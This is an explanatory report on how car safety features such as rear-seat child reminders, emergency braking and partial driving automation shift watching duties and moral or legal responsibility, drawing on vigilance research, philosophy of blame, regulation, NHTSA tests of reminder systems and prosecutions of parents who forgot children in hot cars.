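# Safety features that shift moral responsibility away from human users

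## What it means for a machine to take over a watching task

Some safety features take over watching that a person used to do. A car may remind its driver to check the back seat before walking away, or steer and brake by itself on a motorway while the driver watches. Designers add such features because people miss things, but the features do too. When that leads to harm, a court, an insurer or a family has to decide whether the driver, the manufacturer or nobody should answer for it.

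Suppose one driver has a child asleep in the back of a car that normally gives a rear-seat alert at the end of a trip. The driver has come to rely on the alert, and one morning it doesn't sound. Another driver has a car that steers and holds its speed on the motorway, and has seen it do so for months without a mistake. One evening it fails to brake for a stopped truck. In both cases the machine missed something, and so did a person who could have caught it. Whether the two drivers deserve the same judgment depends on what each still had to do, and on whether a person could realistically do it.

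### Why people watch badly

A watching task, which psychologists call a vigilance task, is a job of staying alert for a rare event and acting when it happens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor the environment and detect rare but critical stimuli, and gives driving on a long, straight highway with little traffic as one example. Checking the back seat fits the definition more loosely because it doesn't require continuous monitoring. The rare event is a trip that departs from the driver's routine, and the difficulty is remembering to look.

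Research on watching tasks began with a military failure during the Second World War. British airmen watched radar screens on long flights over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips of German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a flight went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

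Mackworth built what became the Clock Test. A six-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface one step a second, occasionally skipping a step, and the observer had only to report the skips. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or roughly one movement in a hundred. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours separated by a half-hour break. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first 30 minutes and then more slowly over the rest of the two hours. The people who took the break recovered fully. Many later experiments have found the same early drop.

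Observers already miss many signals before the 10 percent fall begins. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories. Observers caught between 67 and 85 percent of the signals at the start, and between about 50 and 75 percent after 80 to 120 minutes.

The laboratory work gives good reason to expect a supervising driver's attention to decline, but it is little help in predicting by how much. The observers in those experiments saw about thirty signals an hour, while a driver supervising a good system may wait weeks for one, and people detect signals less well as they become rarer. On the other hand, a truck across the lane is far easier to see than a skipped step on a dial.

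For questions of blame, the cause of the decline matters at least as much as its size, and psychologists still dispute the cause. Observers may lose sensitivity, meaning they get worse at telling a signal from its background. They may also become more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure about, or stop attending for a while because they look away or think about something else. A watcher can hardly help losing sensitivity, but looking away may be partly a choice. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies in which reluctance and lapses of attention predicted the decline more reliably than lost sensitivity did. This finding doesn't settle how many of the lapses were voluntary.

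Mackworth also tested whether telling people the stakes helps. He warned some observers that an aircraft on a second display would enter a danger zone after an hour and that they should then expect more signals. The warning made no difference. Other observers waited for instructions by telephone. After an hour, a message encouraged them to try harder, and their performance rose sharply. Shalev describes the message as motivating, but *The vigilance decrement* groups the phone call with the rest break as an interruption and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect. On either reading, a standing instruction to stay alert, such as a line in an owner's manual, looks like weak protection.

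### Bainbridge's argument

Automation often creates watching tasks. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), makes this argument about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever the technology allows. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, chiefly monitoring the automatic system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot monitor effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Bainbridge observed that making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can copy readings without taking them in.

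The plant's owner installed the machine because it does the job better than the operator. If it weighs more variables, and does so faster, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge wrote. The operator also loses manual skills through disuse, along with a sense of the process's current state. People who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in a quarter or half an hour early to acquire that sense. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency gets no such preparation, and will probably be out of practice when the work is hardest.

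Bainbridge offered an argument, not an experiment, and "impossible" is a stronger word than Mackworth's figures justify. Her reasoning still applies fairly directly to cars, because a car that steers itself into trouble may leave its driver only seconds to respond. She held that when a failure leaves so little time, the response has to be automatic, and that if engineers cannot achieve this and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. Researchers have since studied the supervising driver specifically. Cabrall (2019), for example, proposed a framework for improving people's attention while they supervise driving automation.

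### Four senses of responsibility

Whether a person who misses the rare event is responsible for the result depends on what "responsible" means. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) distinguish four senses, which they take from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. Porter and colleagues count an act or omission as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Many people can meet that test for the same harm, so a jury that divides damages also has to decide how much each of them contributed. Role responsibility covers the duties that come with a position, such as driver, parent or safety operator. Blameworthiness means deserving moral criticism for an outcome. Liability is the legal duty to pay damages or face punishment, and it can fall on someone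 who is not to blame.

Suppose a guest in a small hotel plugs in a phone charger, which overheats during the night and starts a fire that injures other guests. The night clerk is responsible for acting on the fire alarm, but the alarm doesn't sound because the manager disconnected it a week earlier to stop false alarms and told nobody. The guest helped cause the fire but did nothing wrong. The clerk had a duty to respond but no signal to act on. The manager's decision also helped cause the injuries, and the manager deserves the blame. The company that owns the hotel may have to pay the injured guests even if its directors knew nothing, because the law commonly makes employers liable for what their staff do at work.

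A machine can occupy only some of these positions. Porter and colleagues argue that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks, but cannot have moral or legal duties, deserve blame or bear liability, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does and no legal system treats it as a person. So when a feature takes over a watching task, the machine does the work but cannot take on the duty. The duty stays with the user, passes to another person or a company, or lapses. If it lapses, there may be a responsibility gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible for a harm done through a machine. If it stays with a user who can no longer perform it, that user may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a system's failure despite having had little control over it.

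Philosophers usually make blame depend on control and knowledge. The person must have been able to affect the outcome by doing something reasonably open to them, and must have known of the danger or ought to have known. The hotel clerk fails the knowledge condition because the only source of warning had failed and the clerk had no reason to suspect this.

Both conditions come in degrees, and both drivers fall somewhere in the middle. The driver with the child had complete physical control, because opening a door would have been enough, but did not have in mind the one fact that mattered. The driver on the motorway had a brake pedal within reach but perhaps two seconds to see that the car was not going to stop, so the pedal gave that driver little control. Porter and colleagues apply a similar test to the duties themselves. They say a role should be clearly stated, suited to its context, achievable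 given the person's abilities and support, and compatible with their other duties. Their example of an unachievable duty is having a human take over an automated vehicle instantly.

People can also be to blame for their own lack of control or knowledge. If a driver fails to see a truck because they were watching a film, not having seen it is no excuse. A driver whose mind drifted after an hour on an empty road has a better excuse. How much better depends partly on whether such lapses are voluntary, which is unsettled.

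### What a feature can do, and what it leaves to the person

A safety feature can remind a person to watch, warn of a danger it has detected, step in when the person has not acted, or replace the person.

The back-seat alert is a reminder. The simplest kind, the door-logic reminder, detects when someone opens a rear door before or early in the trip, then prompts the driver at the end to check the back seat. It does not sense whether anyone is there. The driver is still fully responsible for looking when the alert comes and for remembering to look when it doesn't.

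Forward collision warning goes further, because the car detects the danger. The US braking standard requires it on all new light vehicles, and Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarifies what the visual and audio signals must be like. The driver now has help noticing danger but still has a duty to keep looking, because the system will not catch everything. Braking is entirely up to the driver.

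Automatic emergency braking is a backup that brakes the car when a collision is close and the driver has not braked, or not hard enough. US rules require it on nearly all new light vehicles from September 2029. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, proposed moving that deadline to September 2031. Its notice, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports that 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. That is a good practical reason why drivers must still watch and brake as if the backup did not exist. The proposal also includes procedures to verify that a braking system can detect its own malfunction and alert the driver, which partly addresses Bainbridge's worry about an alarm that fails unnoticed.

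A backup that works as intended adds a second watcher without reducing the first one's work, but people may still be tempted to rely on it. A driver who looks at a phone, expecting the car to brake if needed, has made the backup the main watcher, although the manufacturer has not agreed to that use and the law does not provide for it.

A vehicle without driver's controls replaces the human driver. In June 2026 NHTSA began the process of dropping the manual brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated system will drive (*Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*). A passenger in such a vehicle has no duty to watch the road and no means of acting on what they see. Any duty of care over the driving must therefore rest with the companies that build and run the vehicle, though a parent riding in it is still responsible for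 taking their child out at the end of the trip.

Cars that do much of the driving but keep a human in reserve fall between the backup and the full replacement. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into numbered levels, and the difference that matters here is who must watch. At Level 2, partial automation, the system steers and controls speed while the driver must watch the road throughout. The driver is left waiting for a rare event, which is the job Mackworth's observers did badly and the position of the driver who met the stopped truck. In emergency braking the machine does the waiting, which suits it better because it does not get bored.

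At Level 3, conditional automation, the system does all the driving in set conditions, and the user may look away. The user's remaining duty is to respond to a takeover request, the system's signal to resume driving. A clear signal is easier to notice than a hazard on an empty road, but a person who has been reading needs time to work out what the traffic is doing. At Level 4, the system also does all the driving in set conditions, but nobody in the vehicle has to watch or be ready to take over while those conditions last. If something goes wrong, the system must bring the vehicle to a safe state.

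## Rear-seat reminders: what the law requires and what the systems detect

From 1998 to 2025, 1,041 children in the United States died of heatstroke in vehicles, about 37 a year, by the count in GlobalAutoRegs' *Status of NHTSA's Research on Unattended Child Reminder Systems (UCRS)* (2026). The yearly figure has varied without much of a trend. There were 53 deaths each in 2018 and 2019, 29 in 2023, and 70 in 2024 and 2025 combined. Young children are especially at risk because their bodies can heat up three to five times faster than an adult's.

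Reminding the driver could prevent only some of these deaths. Prasad and Snyder (2024), in *Testing Rear-Door-Logic Based Unattended Child Reminder Systems*, a study for NHTSA, report that a caregiver had forgotten the child in 52 percent of the deaths up to 2023, often in the mistaken belief that they had already dropped the child off at childcare. In 24 percent the child had got into the vehicle without the caregiver knowing, and in 21 percent the caregiver had knowingly left the child there. An end-of-trip alert doesn't help in either of these cases, because a child who climbs into a parked car has no driver to be reminded, and a caregiver who knowingly leaves a child hasn't forgotten them. So even if every driver obeyed every alert, the alerts could prevent only about half of the deaths, or some 19 a year.

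### What Congress required

Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced the Hot Cars Act in 2017. Congress passed a version of it in 2021 as part of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act.

The resulting duty, in 49 U.S.C. § 32304B, is narrow. NHTSA must require new passenger vehicles under 10,000 pounds to have "a system to alert the operator to check rear-designated seating positions" after the operator turns off the engine. The alert must include a distinct sound and visual signal, and may add vibration. The section is titled "Child safety", but the duty doesn't mention children or require cars to detect whether anyone is in the back. A car that gave the alert after every trip, even with the back seat empty, could comply. Because the alert comes when the engine is turned off, it doesn't protect a child who later climbs into the parked car.

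Press accounts sometimes overstate what the law requires. Butso (2026) writes in *The technology to prevent hot car deaths exists. Why isn't it standard?* that the law orders a rule on technology that detects movement in idle cars. But the statute's text supports Cooper Lohr, a policy analyst at Consumer Reports, who in the same article calls the law a "pared-down version" of Blumenthal's bill and says it leaves NHTSA free to accept door logic as the standard.

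Congress gave NHTSA two years, until November 2023, to issue the rule. NHTSA missed the deadline and still had not issued the rule in August 2026. Once a rule is final, compliance begins on September 1 of the first calendar year that starts at least two years later. If NHTSA finished one in the middle of 2027, manufacturers would have until September 2030 to comply.

In 2019, two trade groups that later merged into the Alliance for Automotive Innovation voluntarily committed their members to making rear-seat alerts standard in passenger cars by model year 2025. The alert would combine a sound with a visual signal and come on after the driver turned off the engine. Congress ordered nearly the same alert two years later. By November 2024, reminders were available in 263 models, five times as many as in 2019, according to the Alliance's *Automakers* (2024).

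Amber Rollins, who directs the advocacy group Kids and Car Safety, told Butso that the commitment was an "obvious attempt to avoid a regulation." The Alliance replied that automakers had been proactive and that the technology was now ubiquitous. Because of the commitment, most new cars would already meet a rule that required only a reminder, so such a rule would add little. A rule could make a larger difference by requiring occupant detection, in which the car senses whether a person is in the seat.

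NHTSA has taken only a preliminary step towards requiring rear-seat occupant detection. It plans an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which invites comments before an agency proposes a rule, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Pediatric Vehicular Heatstroke* (2026), a summary of slides from a research day in November 2025. A proposed rule and a final rule would still have to follow. *Safety advocates push for backseat technology as AZ ranks fourth* (Warren, 2026) reports from Arizona that advocates were still pressing for detection in all new vehicles in late September 2026. As of December 2026, three years after the deadline, the statute's instruction to NHTSA has not yet led to a requirement for any manufacturer.

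Some people have tried to pass a requirement at the state level. A 2026 Maryland bill, also called the Hot Cars Act, would ban the sale of certain newer vehicles without a rear occupant alert system, starting in October 2029. The Maryland General Assembly's *Motor Vehicles* (2026) lists a committee hearing on February 19 and no vote.

### Door logic and its gaps

Most reminders on the US market use door logic. Typically, opening and closing a rear door arms the reminder if the car is running or starts within ten minutes. When the driver turns the engine off, a chime sounds and a message such as "Look in Rear Seat" appears for about ten seconds. Putting a bag of groceries in the back arms the reminder just as putting a baby there does. In several General Motors models, the alert comes on even if the child got out earlier in the trip.

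Prasad and Snyder tested 12 vehicles with door logic in six scenarios, each ending with a dummy alone in the back seat. They tested the Nissan Rogue in both of its alert modes, giving 13 sets of results. On simple trips, every vehicle gave some alert at the end. But in 24 of 74 tests, the vehicle gave no alert while the dummy was still inside.

Thirteen of those 24 tests simulated a child climbing into an unlocked, parked car, which none of the vehicles could alert anyone to. Another nine involved a stop for fuel. The test driver put the dummy in the back, drove to the stop, and switched off the engine, which set off the alert even though the driver was about to get back in. The driver then continued without opening a rear door. Nine of the 13 systems gave no second alert at the end of the trip because switching off the engine at the fuel stop had disarmed them.

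The Ford Maverick, Subaru Forester and Nissan Rogue did give an alert after the fuel stop, because their reminders stay armed until someone opens a rear door again. The other nine therefore failed because of a design choice about when the system resets, which manufacturers could change without adding a sensor. The Rogue's approach also failed when the test driver let one of two children out partway through the trip. Opening the rear door cancelled the reminder, so the Rogue gave no alert for the child who remained. This accounts for the last two tests without an alert, one in each mode.

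The researchers chose the scenarios to cover a range of situations, so the 24 silent tests don't measure how often reminders fail on ordinary trips. In 22 of those tests, the silence wasn't a malfunction, because the owner's manuals hadn't described an alert for those situations. The other two tests, both of the Rogue, are less clear. Prasad and Snyder say that its manual didn't describe an alert for the child who remained, yet they count both tests among six in which the Rogue departed from its manual. A driver who relied on the reminder wasn't necessarily careless, because the manuals for the Toyota Camry and Hyundai Tucson didn't mention that switching off the vehicle would disarm it. Someone who had read either manual carefully would still have had no warning about the fuel stop.

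Drivers can also miss an alert that does sound. In nine of the 12 vehicles, Prasad and Snyder judged the chime to be the same as another sound in the vehicle, such as the seat-belt reminder or the sound of shifting into Park. Owners could turn the reminder off permanently in every vehicle, and none had a dedicated dashboard light showing it was off. Only the Maverick displayed a message every six months offering to turn it back on. If two parents share a car, one could turn off the reminder while the other still expects it.

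### Ultrasonic and radar sensing

Hyundai and Kia offer a second stage that uses ultrasonic sensors to detect movement from changes in the echoes. According to Prasad and Snyder's summary of the 2022 Tucson manual, this stage starts after the door-logic alert has appeared and the driver has closed and locked the car. If something moves, the horn sounds for about 25 seconds, and it can repeat up to eight times. The sensors keep working for up to eight hours. Drivers who subscribe to the company's connected service can also get a message by phone or email, according to Consumer Reports' *Guide to Rear Seat Reminder Systems*.

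Unlike a message on the dashboard, an alarm outside the car can reach a passer-by or a driver who has walked away. However, the second stage may miss some of the same cases as the first. If the sensors start only after the door-logic alert, as the Tucson's manual describes, a fuel stop that silences the alert may also prevent the sensors from starting. Prasad and Snyder did not test this, but they found that one press of a button on the first message disables the second stage, so a driver could easily disable it by accident.

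Ultrasonic sensors can also miss passengers. Kia's *Rear occupant alert (ROA) system*, a page of its 2026 owner's manual, warns that the alert may not operate if the movement is small or brief, if a blanket covers the passenger, or if a child is sitting without a car seat. A baby asleep under a blanket meets the first two conditions. A car wash can trigger a false alarm, as can wind or insects if a window is open. Emily Thomas of Consumer Reports told Butso that the sensors detect large movements but cannot distinguish a child's movements from others.

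Radar can detect much smaller movements. The sensor emits radio waves, which pass through a blanket, and measures changes in the reflections as a chest rises and falls. Genesis, Hyundai's luxury brand, introduced this in 2022, and Toyota, Audi, Volvo, Hyundai and Kia now use it in some models. According to *Genesis GV70's Rear Seat Radar*, a page from Kids and Car Safety, a sensor in the roof above the rear seats checks for movement after the driver switches off the ignition. If it detects any, the car sounds its horn, flashes its hazard lights and, for subscribers, sends a notification to the driver's phone. Because radar senses the child directly, a manufacturer could in principle also use it to find a child who climbs into a parked car, but only if the sensor stays on or turns back on after the car is parked.

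So far, NHTSA has found radar less dependable than this description suggests. The agency tested the Genesis GV70, the Toyota Sienna and other vehicles with dummies that simulate newborn infants, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that detection rates varied between vehicles and between seats. According to Butso, preliminary results show that the Genesis and the Toyota failed to alert drivers to a dummy left inside. NHTSA had not published the full study by August 2026. Some of the misses may be due to the dummies, which only imitate a breathing child, so the radar may miss fewer real infants. But parents buying one of these cars can't yet know how reliable the radar is in the seat where their child will sit.

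Sensors meant to detect a child also give false alarms. Kia says pets, falling boxes, metal or liquid objects, and shaking of the locked car can cause them in one such system.

### What manufacturers tell drivers about their own duty

Manufacturers tell drivers to keep checking the rear seats, whatever technology the system uses. Mazda's *Rear Seat Alert (Some Models)* says, "Do not rely completely on the system," and tells drivers to always look at the rear seats when they leave. Kia gives the same instruction to owners of its motion-sensing system. The Cadillac XT4 manual on ManualsLib tells drivers to check before getting out and explains that the alert does not directly detect objects. Chevrolet's *Rear Seat Reminder* states that the feature "does not detect people, animals or objects in the rear seat."

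Governments have given similar advice. Transport Canada's *Rear-occupant alert systems* says the systems are not meant to replace drivers' attention and judgment. In 2012, when most available products were add-on devices, NHTSA's administrator said "we cannot recommend parents and caregivers rely on technology" to prevent these deaths, according to NHTSA's *New Research Says Current Warning Systems Designed to Detect Children*.

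The industry's publicity gives a different impression. The Alliance's press release of November 2024 describes the reminders as technology that "notifies caregivers when a child is left unattended in the vehicle." Door logic responds only to the door, so it would give the same reminder if the seat were empty. A parent who had seen the publicity but not the manual could reasonably believe that the car would detect their child. Any later judgment about what the parent ought to have known should consider both the manufacturer's manual and the industry's publicity.

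Telling drivers always to check the rear seat is also somewhat odd, because a driver who checks after every trip doesn't need a reminder. The reminder is for drivers who won't think to check, and they are unlikely to think of the manual either.

### How rarely an alert matters

Parents may start ignoring an alert that is almost always unnecessary. Consumer Reports (2023) raised this concern in a letter to NHTSA and argued that an alert based on occupant detection would be much more effective than an end-of-trip reminder.

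Rough arithmetic shows why the concern is plausible. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 million cars have door-logic reminders and that each gives 200 alerts a year, for a total of 10 billion. Even if all of the roughly 19 yearly deaths of forgotten children happened in those cars, only about one alert in 500 million would come at the end of a trip that led to a death. By comparison, the pointer in Mackworth's experiment skipped about once in every hundred steps, and people still missed many of the skips.

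The estimate is based on deaths, so it leaves out forgotten children who survive, for example because a parent soon remembers, a stranger sees them, or a reminder works. If there were a thousand such children for every death, about one alert in 500,000 would concern a forgotten child. That is about a thousand times the estimated rate, but a driver who gets 200 alerts a year would still expect to wait some 2,500 years for such an alert. The reminder may be worth having anyway, since responding takes only a glance, but experience gives the driver almost no reason to keep looking.

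Occupant detection could make needless alerts much rarer. If each of the 50 million cars gave one false alarm a year, there would be 50 million false alarms instead of 10 billion mostly needless reminders. A driver who hears the horn once a year has more reason to go back and look than one who hears a chime every day.

However, better detection also gives drivers more reason to rely on the car. A driver learns very little about whether the back seat is empty when a door-logic reminder stays silent, but can reasonably take a good radar system's silence as evidence that nobody is there, and may gradually stop looking. The sensor then does the checking in practice, even though the manual still assigns it to the driver. Such a system would probably save lives overall if it caught enough of the children whom drivers forget. But when it missed a child, a person would be less likely to catch the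 mistake, and the manufacturer's instruction to keep looking would be a weaker reason to put all the blame on the driver.

### Ratings in Europe and draft rules at the United Nations

Euro NCAP, an organisation that publishes safety ratings of new cars, has given points for child-presence detection systems since 2023. Its *CPD Test and Assessment Protocol* (2024) distinguishes direct sensing, which tracks heartbeat, breathing, movement or another sign of life, from indirect sensing, which infers that a passenger may be present from signals such as door openings or pressure on a seat. Indirect sensing stopped earning points in 2025, although manufacturers can still sell cars in Europe with systems based on door openings. US law would allow NHTSA to accept those systems as full compliance.

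Euro NCAP's protocol also covers in more detail what happens after the first warning. According to Prasad and Snyder, it rewards alerts outside the vehicle, but not inside, once the car is off. It also requires more than a short button push to turn the system off. If nobody responds, the warnings escalate, and the protocol provides for intervention, in which the car itself acts to reduce the danger, for instance by cooling the cabin or calling for help. Escalation and intervention could help some children whom a parent left knowingly, because they don't depend on that parent changing their mind. They also make the feature a backup for when the driver doesn't act, rather than only a reminder.

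A United Nations working group on children left in vehicles is drafting regulations that countries could adopt as law, but it has not settled how much sensing to require in cars and light vans. The August draft in GlobalAutoRegs' *Children left in vehicles* (2026) covers vehicles up to 3,500 kilograms, defines a child as someone up to about six years old, and allows either indirect or direct sensing. CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, objected in September that door logic has known weaknesses and is not enough by itself, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Input for deliberations on Children Left in Light Vehicles* (2026). Suppliers would profit from selling more sensors, but NHTSA's tests support the objection.

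The group is further along with buses, for which it has chosen a method that needs no child sensor. Switching off the bus starts a system that the driver can disarm only with a device behind the rearmost seat. The driver has five minutes to reach it on a bus with 25 or more passenger seats, and three minutes on a smaller one. If the driver doesn't disarm the system in time, lights and an alarm outside the bus operate in cycles for at least ten minutes. Australia has required a similar system on new school buses since July 2013, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The UN group planned to submit its bus regulation as a working document to the December 2026 session of its parent body, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *CLIV informal group status report to GRSP* (2026).

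The bus system leaves the driver to check for children and makes the check hard to forget. Bainbridge's objection to making operators keep a log partly applies here, because a tired driver could walk down the aisle without properly checking the seats. Still, a driver who has to walk past every row is much more likely to notice a child than one who only hears a chime at the front.

Of the cars Prasad and Snyder tested, the Nissan Rogue in its horn mode comes closest to this. The horn sounds eight seconds after the driver gets out and closes the door, unless someone has opened a rear door. This gives the driver a strong reason to go to the back of the car, but the driver has to do so even when the only thing on the seat is a bag. An owner who gets tired of this can switch to the Rogue's other mode, which has no horn and gave no alert in the tests after the driver got out.

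## When a parent forgets: blame, prosecution and what an alert changes

Rear-seat reminders exist for drivers who put a child in the car and forget about the child by the end of the trip. How much blame such a driver deserves depends partly on how the lapse happens and partly on how much anyone can fairly expect of a person's memory.

### How a parent loses track of a child

The psychologist David Diamond (2019), in *When a child dies of heatstroke*, explains the lapse as a failure of prospective memory, which people use to carry out a plan later. A parent who means to stop at day care has to recall the plan at the right turning, but driving a familiar route to work is a habit that can take very little conscious thought. Habits depend on the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain. The plan depends on the frontal and parietal cortex and on the hippocampus, which stores the fact that the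 child is in the car today. According to Diamond, the two systems compete. If the habit system prevails, the driver goes straight to work unless something brings the plan back to mind, such as a noise from the child or the sight of a nappy bag. The driver then assumes that the drop-off took place, and this assumption becomes a false memory.

His main example is Lyn Balfour, a Virginia mother whose nine-month-old son died in March 2007. She had slept little. Her husband was in the front passenger seat for part of the drive, so the baby's bag was on the rear floor instead of in its usual place beside her. The baby fell asleep in an old car seat behind her, where he had never sat before. After dropping off her husband, she took two urgent phone calls, then drove to work. During the day she looked at her son's picture on her desk, confident that he was at day care. Prosecutors charged her with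 second-degree murder and later reduced the charge to involuntary manslaughter. She was acquitted at trial.

Some parts of Diamond's account have good experimental support. People can forget an intention less than a minute after a mild distraction. Brain scans show reduced activity in the hippocampus during tasks in which the basal ganglia dominate, and experiments on rodents also suggest that the two regions compete. For the false memory, Diamond cites experiments in which people studied lists of related words, such as "nurse", "hospital" and "surgery". Many later recalled confidently that "doctor" had been on the list when it hadn't.

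None of these experiments involved forgetting a child. Diamond applies their findings to children left in cars by drawing on cases he has reviewed, some as an expert witness. In those cases, the evidence of what the driver was thinking comes mainly from the driver. The factors he lists, including poor sleep, stress and a change of routine, are common among parents of babies, so finding them after a death doesn't show they caused it.

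The broader claim that careful people can forget something this important doesn't depend on the brain scans. In three of Diamond's cases, a passenger in the car also lost track of the child. He also cites a survey in which about a quarter of parents of young children said they had lost awareness of a child at some time during a drive. That is much less serious than walking away from the car, but the difference is often luck, such as whether the child makes a noise, a passer-by looks in, or the day is cool.

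An earlier safety measure probably made forgetting easier. In the 1990s airbags were killing small children in front seats, so safety campaigns told parents to put children in the back. Parents who followed this advice lost an effortless reminder that the child was in the car. Breitfeld (2020), in *Hot-Car Deaths and Forgotten-Baby Syndrome*, points out that from the front, a rear-facing car seat looks the same whether or not there is a baby in it. Kids and Car Safety's *U.S. Child Hot Car Death Data Analysis* lists 19 children who died after someone unknowingly left them in a car in 1990–1994, and 137 in 2015–2019. The group may have missed more of the early deaths than of the later ones, so the true rise could be smaller.

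### Whether forgetting deserves blame

The philosopher George Sher discusses a similar lapse in his book *Who Knew?* (2009). A woman named Alessandra drives to her children's school on a hot day and leaves her dog in the car because the errand is usually quick. Inside, trouble with the children distracts her and she forgets the dog. A few hours later, it is unconscious. Sher argues that people blame Alessandra, although she never decided to endanger the dog and didn't know she was doing so.

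Sher argues against what he calls the searchlight view, on which people are responsible only for what they are aware of as they act. He thinks the view is attractive because someone deciding what to do can use only the facts they have in mind. But people also judge conduct from outside and afterwards, when they can take more into account. On Sher's theory, Alessandra is responsible if she fell below an objective standard and her lack of awareness came from her own attitudes, dispositions and traits. She must also have been able to do better, because a person "should have known" only what they could have known.

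Diamond's account makes it harder to apply this theory to parents. If anyone with a healthy brain can forget a plan on a familiar road after a bad night, the lapse reveals little about the particular parent. Sher could answer that the lapse still came from the parent's own mind. Ferzan objects that it is then unclear whether the parent is being blamed for the act, for their character, or just for the way the mind works. She also opposes punishing negligence, arguing that people can't directly control whether they remember something, though they can do something beforehand to help themselves remember. She adds that forgetting is not a sign of a moral defect, because everyone forgets things.

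Murray and Vargas argue in *Vigilance and Control* that a lapse can be culpable even though no one chooses it. In their example, Randy promises a friend that he will buy bourbon on his way to the office, but starts thinking about a paper he is writing and forgets. By vigilance they mean the capacity to bring a relevant consideration to mind when it matters, which is broader than watching for a rare signal. Randy had the information he needed and the capacity to recall it, and his promise makes it reasonable to expect him to use that capacity. On their view, he is to blame because he failed to meet a reasonable demand that he was able to meet. They contrast him with Faye, who badly needs money but walks past a shop without knowing that its next customer will win a large prize. She is not to blame for missing the prize, because she never had that information.

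A parent who buckled in a child half an hour ago is in Randy's position, not Faye's. The theory requires the parent to make some effort to make remembering likely, but not to think about the child throughout the drive. Murray and Vargas mention writing a note or setting a phone reminder. Parents can choose whether to take such precautions, even though no one chooses to forget. In *The Place of the Trace*, Murray argues that some kinds of negligence can be explained only by tracing the blame back to an earlier exercise of control.

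Few parents see a reason to prepare. Kids and Car Safety's *Research Shows That Anyone Could Forget Kids in Hot Cars*, a reprint of a Consumer Reports article, recommends reminders that are on by default, because most parents don't believe they could forget a child and might never switch one on. Murray and Vargas also allow an excuse when something in the situation systematically defeats a person's competence, as when a good navigator is mistaken about which city they are in. A week of broken sleep might qualify, but broken sleep is normal for parents of infants, so if it excuses one of them, it may excuse nearly all.

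Even if forgetting a child is culpable, it is hard to say how culpable. The lapse may be no worse than Randy's, though the result is far worse. A parent has much stronger reasons to guard against forgetting, which adds somewhat to the blame, but whether the child dies can depend on the weather. Murray and Vargas set legal responsibility aside, and their argument does not directly support prison.

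Experiments suggest that most people don't share Ferzan's doubts about blaming the forgetful. In *Responsibility for forgetting*, Murray, Murray and colleagues (2019) found that people hold others responsible for some of what they forget. Judgments varied with how much stress the forgetful person was under, but not with how much care they showed towards the forgotten task. If jurors think the same way, evidence that a parent was under great stress may help the defence more than evidence that the parent was devoted.

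### How prosecutors treat similar cases

Diamond concludes that forgetting a child isn't a crime, because a crime requires awareness that one's action could cause harm, but this overstates the law. The Model Penal Code, which he quotes and many states have drawn on, includes negligence among the guilty states of mind, and a negligent person is by definition unaware of the risk. The court has to decide whether failing to notice the risk was a gross departure from reasonable care. For some offences, though, the prosecutor has to prove recklessness, which means knowing of a risk and taking it anyway.

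The best available figures on outcomes come from Kids and Car Safety and cover deaths from 1990 to 2020.

| Legal outcome | Child unknowingly left | Child knowingly left |
|---|---|---|
| Not charged | 41% | 9% |
| Convicted, including plea deals | 32% | 69% |
| Charged, not convicted | 11% | 6% |
| Charged, result unknown | 8% | 15% |
| Outcome unknown | 8% | 1% |

Prosecutors brought charges in at least 51 percent of the cases in which someone had forgotten a child. About three in four of the charges whose outcome the group knows led to a conviction. The group reports that many defendants accept a plea deal to avoid possible jail time or because they cannot face a legal battle after losing a child.

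Kids and Car Safety campaigns against these prosecutions, and the figures depend on how its database sorts the deaths. Other published figures don't provide much of a check. The Journalist's Resource summarises a 2021 study of 541 cases from 2000 to 2016, in which authorities pursued charges in 58 percent. But that figure isn't limited to forgotten children, and the group's director, Amber Rollins, and its founder, Janette Fennell, co-wrote the study. FOX 13's *Report finds 'urgent need' for prevention against child hot car deaths* gives the group's own updated figures for all hot-car deaths from 1990 to 2023, with no charges in about 43 percent and a conviction or plea deal in 32 percent.

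Breitfeld, a former prosecutor who argues against charging forgetful parents, describes five cases with similar facts. An Ohio prosecutor declined to charge a scientist who had worked all day believing her daughter was at day care. He explained that the closest offences required recklessness, which is "more than a mistake, even if it's a deadly mistake." In Oregon, police arrested a nurse practitioner for manslaughter, but the prosecutor dismissed the case. An Arkansas prosecutor investigated a judge for six months and then charged him with negligent homicide, but the jury acquitted him. An Iowa hospital executive faced up to twelve years in prison before a judge found her not guilty.

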